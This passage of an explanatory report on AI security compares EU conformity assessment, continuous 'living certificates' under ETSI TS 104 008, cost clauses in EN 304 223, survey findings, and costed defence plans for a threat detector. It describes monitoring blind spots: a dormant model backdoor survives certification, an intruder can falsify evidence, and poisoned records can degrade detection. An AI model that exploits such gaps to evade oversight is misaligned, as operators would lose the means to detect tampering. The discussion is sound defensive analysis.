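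| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics, with exceptions for police, immigration and asylum authorities | A notified body |
| High-risk products such as medical devices | Depends on the procedure in the product's own law |
| Vehicles | Nobody, as far as the AI Act's requirements are concerned |

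The provider of the water company's pressure monitor would therefore assess its own product, even though a failure could endanger the public. It would do so even if there were no harmonised standard, whereas a biometrics provider would then have to use a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, argue that the Act neglects risks specific to AI because it relies on older product laws.

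Self-assessment is cheaper, and the provider knows the system best, but the provider also wants the system to pass. An outside assessor is more independent, but not completely, because the provider is its customer. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this arrangement. An outside assessor who sees only a summary may also learn less than a buyer who reads the full test report. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) devotes a chapter to the problems of the outside assessment market, so buyers may struggle to find a qualified assessor.

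The UK has a cheaper option for the ordinary software around a model. Crowell & Moring's *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight* describes a self-assessment form, published alongside a government code on software security, that suppliers can give their customers. The government is also creating a certification scheme based on the code. A customer might learn from a completed form that a supplier had no process for revoking exposed keys, but the form would not help them find a backdoor in the model's weights.

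### What a certificate can say about a system that changes

A traditional certificate describes the system as it was when the assessor examined it. In the earlier example, poisoned maintenance records lowered the water company's detection rate from 95% to 89% between May and September. A certificate issued in May would have stayed valid throughout. With yearly audits, a fault that begins on a random day continues for an average of six months before the next audit.

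TS 104 008 replaces the yearly audit with a repeating cycle. The organisation first lists the requirements that apply and turns each one into a measurement with a threshold. Stakeholders approve this plan, and approve it again if the system or the requirements change significantly. Software then collects evidence from logs, model parameters and data samples, compares it with the thresholds, and updates the system's status. A new cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as drift or a security anomaly. If the water company had set the threshold at its alarm level of 20 missed intrusions, the detector's status would have changed in the week it missed 22.

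The provider can record the result itself, give it to an outside assessor, or use it to support certification. In the last case, the certification body's computers can read the evidence continuously and automatically renew or revoke a "living certificate".

This is closer to the constant monitoring that Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi wanted than anything in EN 304 223 is, and a provider could also measure divergence from a reference copy. But a living certificate covers only what is measured, so a model with a dormant backdoor would keep its certificate. The provider also supplies the evidence, and an intruder who controlled its systems could falsify the figures to look normal. The certification body can reduce this risk by sending its own test cases unannounced.

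The specification acknowledges that the AI Act does not require continuous assessment, but anticipates that future harmonised standards will. The method is also demanding, because an organisation must have monitoring infrastructure, an AI literacy programme, and people who can turn legal requirements into metrics that a machine can check. A small firm is more likely to buy from a supplier that uses the method than to use it itself.

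A certificate for a changing system should state the exact version, the attacks and thresholds used in the test, the date, and the changes that would make the certificate invalid. The name of a hosted model is not enough to identify the version, because one name can cover many configurations.

### How each text treats cost

Taddeo and colleagues want controls that are "feasible in terms of resources" but concede that the full set may cost too much for ordinary commercial products. They leave smaller firms to choose among the controls.

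EN 304 223 gives operators some discretion in choosing controls for the risks they have identified. They must consider several factors, including implementation cost in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". This discretion does not excuse them from logging, due diligence or testing before deployment. Developers have no equally broad clause, though some of their duties are limited to what is proportionate or possible.

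The weakness of this clause is that the operator's tolerance may not match the public's. A power cut costs an electricity company some revenue, but it could kill a patient on a ventilator at home. An operator whose failures harm other people should count that harm when it decides what is too expensive.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 allows justified alternatives to techniques that are not reasonably attainable, on the grounds that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. A provider could use this clause to explain why it has no certified robustness for a large language model. Price would be a weaker reason for skipping an established technique, although the word "reasonably" leaves room for argument. In either case, the provider must give its reasons in the technical documentation, where an assessor can challenge them.

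The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also reduces some burdens. It extends several of the AI Act's measures for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning about it. EN 304 223 still requires security training to include AI content tailored to each person's role, so a firm that follows the standard may have to provide more training than the Act requires.

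In its May article, ETSI claims that European standard status lowers compliance costs, but gives no figure. The claim is plausible for a supplier that can send the same evidence to many customers. A firm that has bought only one system saves less. The implementation guide, TR 104 128, may help such a firm more, because its worked examples include a mid-size software company's fraud detector. The UK government intended its earlier guide, written for its own code of practice, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

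### The least protected supplier

The usual objection to lighter rules for small firms is that attackers look for the least protected supplier. Suppose an electricity operator has 20 suppliers with access to its network. Nineteen have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and one has a 20% chance. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − 0.99^19 × 0.8 ≈ 34%

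Halving the risk at the 19 better suppliers lowers this to 27%, while bringing the weak one up to their level instead lowers it to 18%. The difference is larger if an attacker can tell which supplier is weakest.

The objection is right that a firm's size is a poor guide to the damage it can do. A small company whose package runs on thousands of servers can expose more organisations than a large company that uses AI only in its own offices. But that doesn't mean every small supplier needs all three of the 2019 requirements. In-house development and a reference copy would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, but revoking one key would have blocked the route the attacker used. Very expensive rules could also drive small suppliers out of business and leave customers dependent on a few large ones, so each breach would affect more customers.

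The fairer rule requires cheap measures from everyone and scales the expensive ones to the harm a failure could cause, including harm to customers. An operator that needs more from a small supplier can pay for it in the contract.

### Survey evidence on what organisations do

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu. The most common approach to securing AI was to use existing general-purpose security tools and processes. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Starting with existing tools is sensible because they can control access and collect logs, but they are less likely to detect poisoned training data or an adversarial example. The respondents volunteered to answer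 questions about AI security, so they may be more interested in it than their peers.

Other surveys suggest that many organisations are dissatisfied with the result. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said that their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to gaps in approval and control. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security leaders surveyed by the consulting firm PwC felt least prepared for threats to AI systems. *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the SANS Institute, which sells security training, found that programmes for governing AI were still at an early stage.

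SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports that 80% of organisations had at least one "security or AI-related incident" in the past year. The figure is weak evidence about attacks on AI, because that category could include an ordinary phishing email and Kiteworks sells data security products.

These headline results don't show how many organisations use adversarial training, compare a system with a reference copy or test against adaptive attacks. The numbers are probably small, since AI-specific products came last in Zeltser's ranking.

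The evidence on what stops organisations is also indirect. Shortages of skills and money are the obvious candidates. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) discusses skills gaps and concludes that successful defence will need new policies and budgets. Supplier secrecy is a separate problem that a bigger budget may not solve. For example, Composer 2's customers could not have checked its Chinese base model before an outsider identified it.

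The evidence on unfinished standards is stronger. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, late standards and late national arrangements for assessment have made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar problem. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that 17 standards were entering the approval process. The first European standard supporting that law appeared only on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. To help firms in the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment, which it plans to revise as the standards develop. A firm that builds its file now will have to update it, but the test results and supplier records should remain useful.

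### One detector in two organisations

Suppose an electricity operator and a 40-person design firm buy the same threat detector. It reads network traffic, raises alerts and can disconnect a machine. The supplier releases a new model every month. The figures below are illustrative guesses for the first year and exclude the purchase price and outside fees.

The design firm mainly fears ransomware. Its list begins with measures that limit the damage from any kind of attack.

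| Order | Design firm's measure | Staff days | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name an owner, list the main threats, and list the detector's accounts and connections | 2 | $0 |
| 2 | Let the detector disconnect laptops but not the file server, and protect its administrator account | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | Read the supplier's test report and component list, and get an emergency contact | 3 | $0 |
| 4 | Fix the installed version and set rules for updates | 2 | $0 |
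| 5 | Store logs separately and review them for just over an hour a week | 8 | $300 |
| 6 | Run 50 harmless staged attacks every quarter | 4 | $100 |
| 7 | Rehearse working without the detector and restoring an old version | 1 | $0 |
| | Total | 21 | $400 |

This is about a tenth of one employee's working year. The staged attacks are a modest test, because even if the detector catches all 50, it could still miss almost 6% of such attacks. The managing director would have to accept in writing that nobody is watching at night, that tampering could go unnoticed for up to three months, and that a backdoor in the supplier's model would probably never be discovered.

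The electricity operator expects patient attackers who want to cause a power cut.

| Order | Electricity operator's measure | Staff days | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name an owner, build a threat model with grid engineers, and list all assets | 15 | $0 |
| 2 | Stop the detector from disconnecting control equipment, and add fixed rules for switching commands | 20 | $2,000 |
| 3 | Negotiate rights to test the model, see data records and receive notice of changes | 25 | $0 |
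| 4 | Check and evaluate each monthly release in isolation | 36 | $5,000 |
| 5 | Add one full-time employee to the round-the-clock security team | 220 | $5,000 |
| 6 | Support an independent test with attacks adapted to the detector | 20 | $2,000 |
| 7 | Run a reference copy and investigate differences | 60 | $26,000 |
| 8 | Rehearse fallback and recovery twice | 16 | $1,000 |
| | Total | 412 | $41,000 |

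That is about two full-time employees. Most of the computing cost is for the reference copy, which is priced as one rented data-centre chip, though a small detector might need much less. The list puts the copy after the staff who would answer its alarms, because an alarm is useless if nobody reads it. If the design firm followed the same list, it would use almost 5% of its workforce to protect a few file servers.

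Neither organisation can adversarially train a model it has bought, so both depend on the supplier to do it. The operator can demand evidence in its contract, but the design firm has little bargaining power. The firm would benefit if the operator let the supplier share a summary of the independent test with other customers. The summary would reveal little about attacks on an office network, but it would show whether the supplier fixes the weaknesses that testers find.

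The operator should also check how the supplier describes the product. Under the Digital Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A detector sold only for cybersecurity would probably not be high-risk, so nobody would have to assess it under the AI Act. If the supplier advertised it as a way to prevent dangerous switching, it could become high-risk, and the supplier would then have to assess it.

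The design firm's list would change if the firm also maintained the operator's substation software through a remote connection. An intruder could then use the firm to reach the grid. The firm would need faster detection and someone on call at night, and the operator would have good reason to pay for both.

### Where the requirements conflict

Security updates should arrive quickly, but tests and reference copies depend on a stable system. EN 304 223 requires developers to provide security updates where possible and operators to deliver them, and it recommends new security testing for major updates. If the operator's test takes two weeks and attackers already exploiting the flaw have a 1% chance of success each day, waiting carries a 13% risk of a successful attack. If the daily chance is 0.01%, that risk is only 0.14%, which may be lower than the risk that the update is faulty or malicious.

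The operator can often avoid the choice by separating software fixes from changes to the model. It can install an urgent fix after a short set of tests, confirm that the hash of the weights is unchanged, and update the reference copy at the same time. It should then measure ordinary divergence again, since new software can change how the system rounds numbers. The operator can delay installing a new model until the full test is complete.

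Disclosing weaknesses can also help attackers. Under EN 304 223, operators shall tell end-users about threats that developers cannot resolve, and should include detailed descriptions. But if the operator emails every employee that the detector misses commands disguised as maintenance, an intruder with one stolen email account could learn how to avoid detection. The operator can tell most staff what to do (for example, confirm maintenance sessions by telephone) and give the technical details only to the people who need them.

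Outside assessment creates another conflict, because each tester who receives the weights or traffic records is one more person who could leak them. EN 304 223 confines non-public training data to training and development environments, so testers who need it should work there instead of taking copies away. A living certificate needs a connection that lets the certification body read evidence. On an isolated grid network, that connection should carry data only outwards, so nobody can use it to send commands in.

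Buying a second detector from an unrelated source makes it less likely that one backdoor will silence every alarm. It also adds another supplier to check and another set of monthly releases to test. On the figures above, testing those releases alone would take 36 more staff days a year. The electricity operator could probably justify that time, but the design firm could not.
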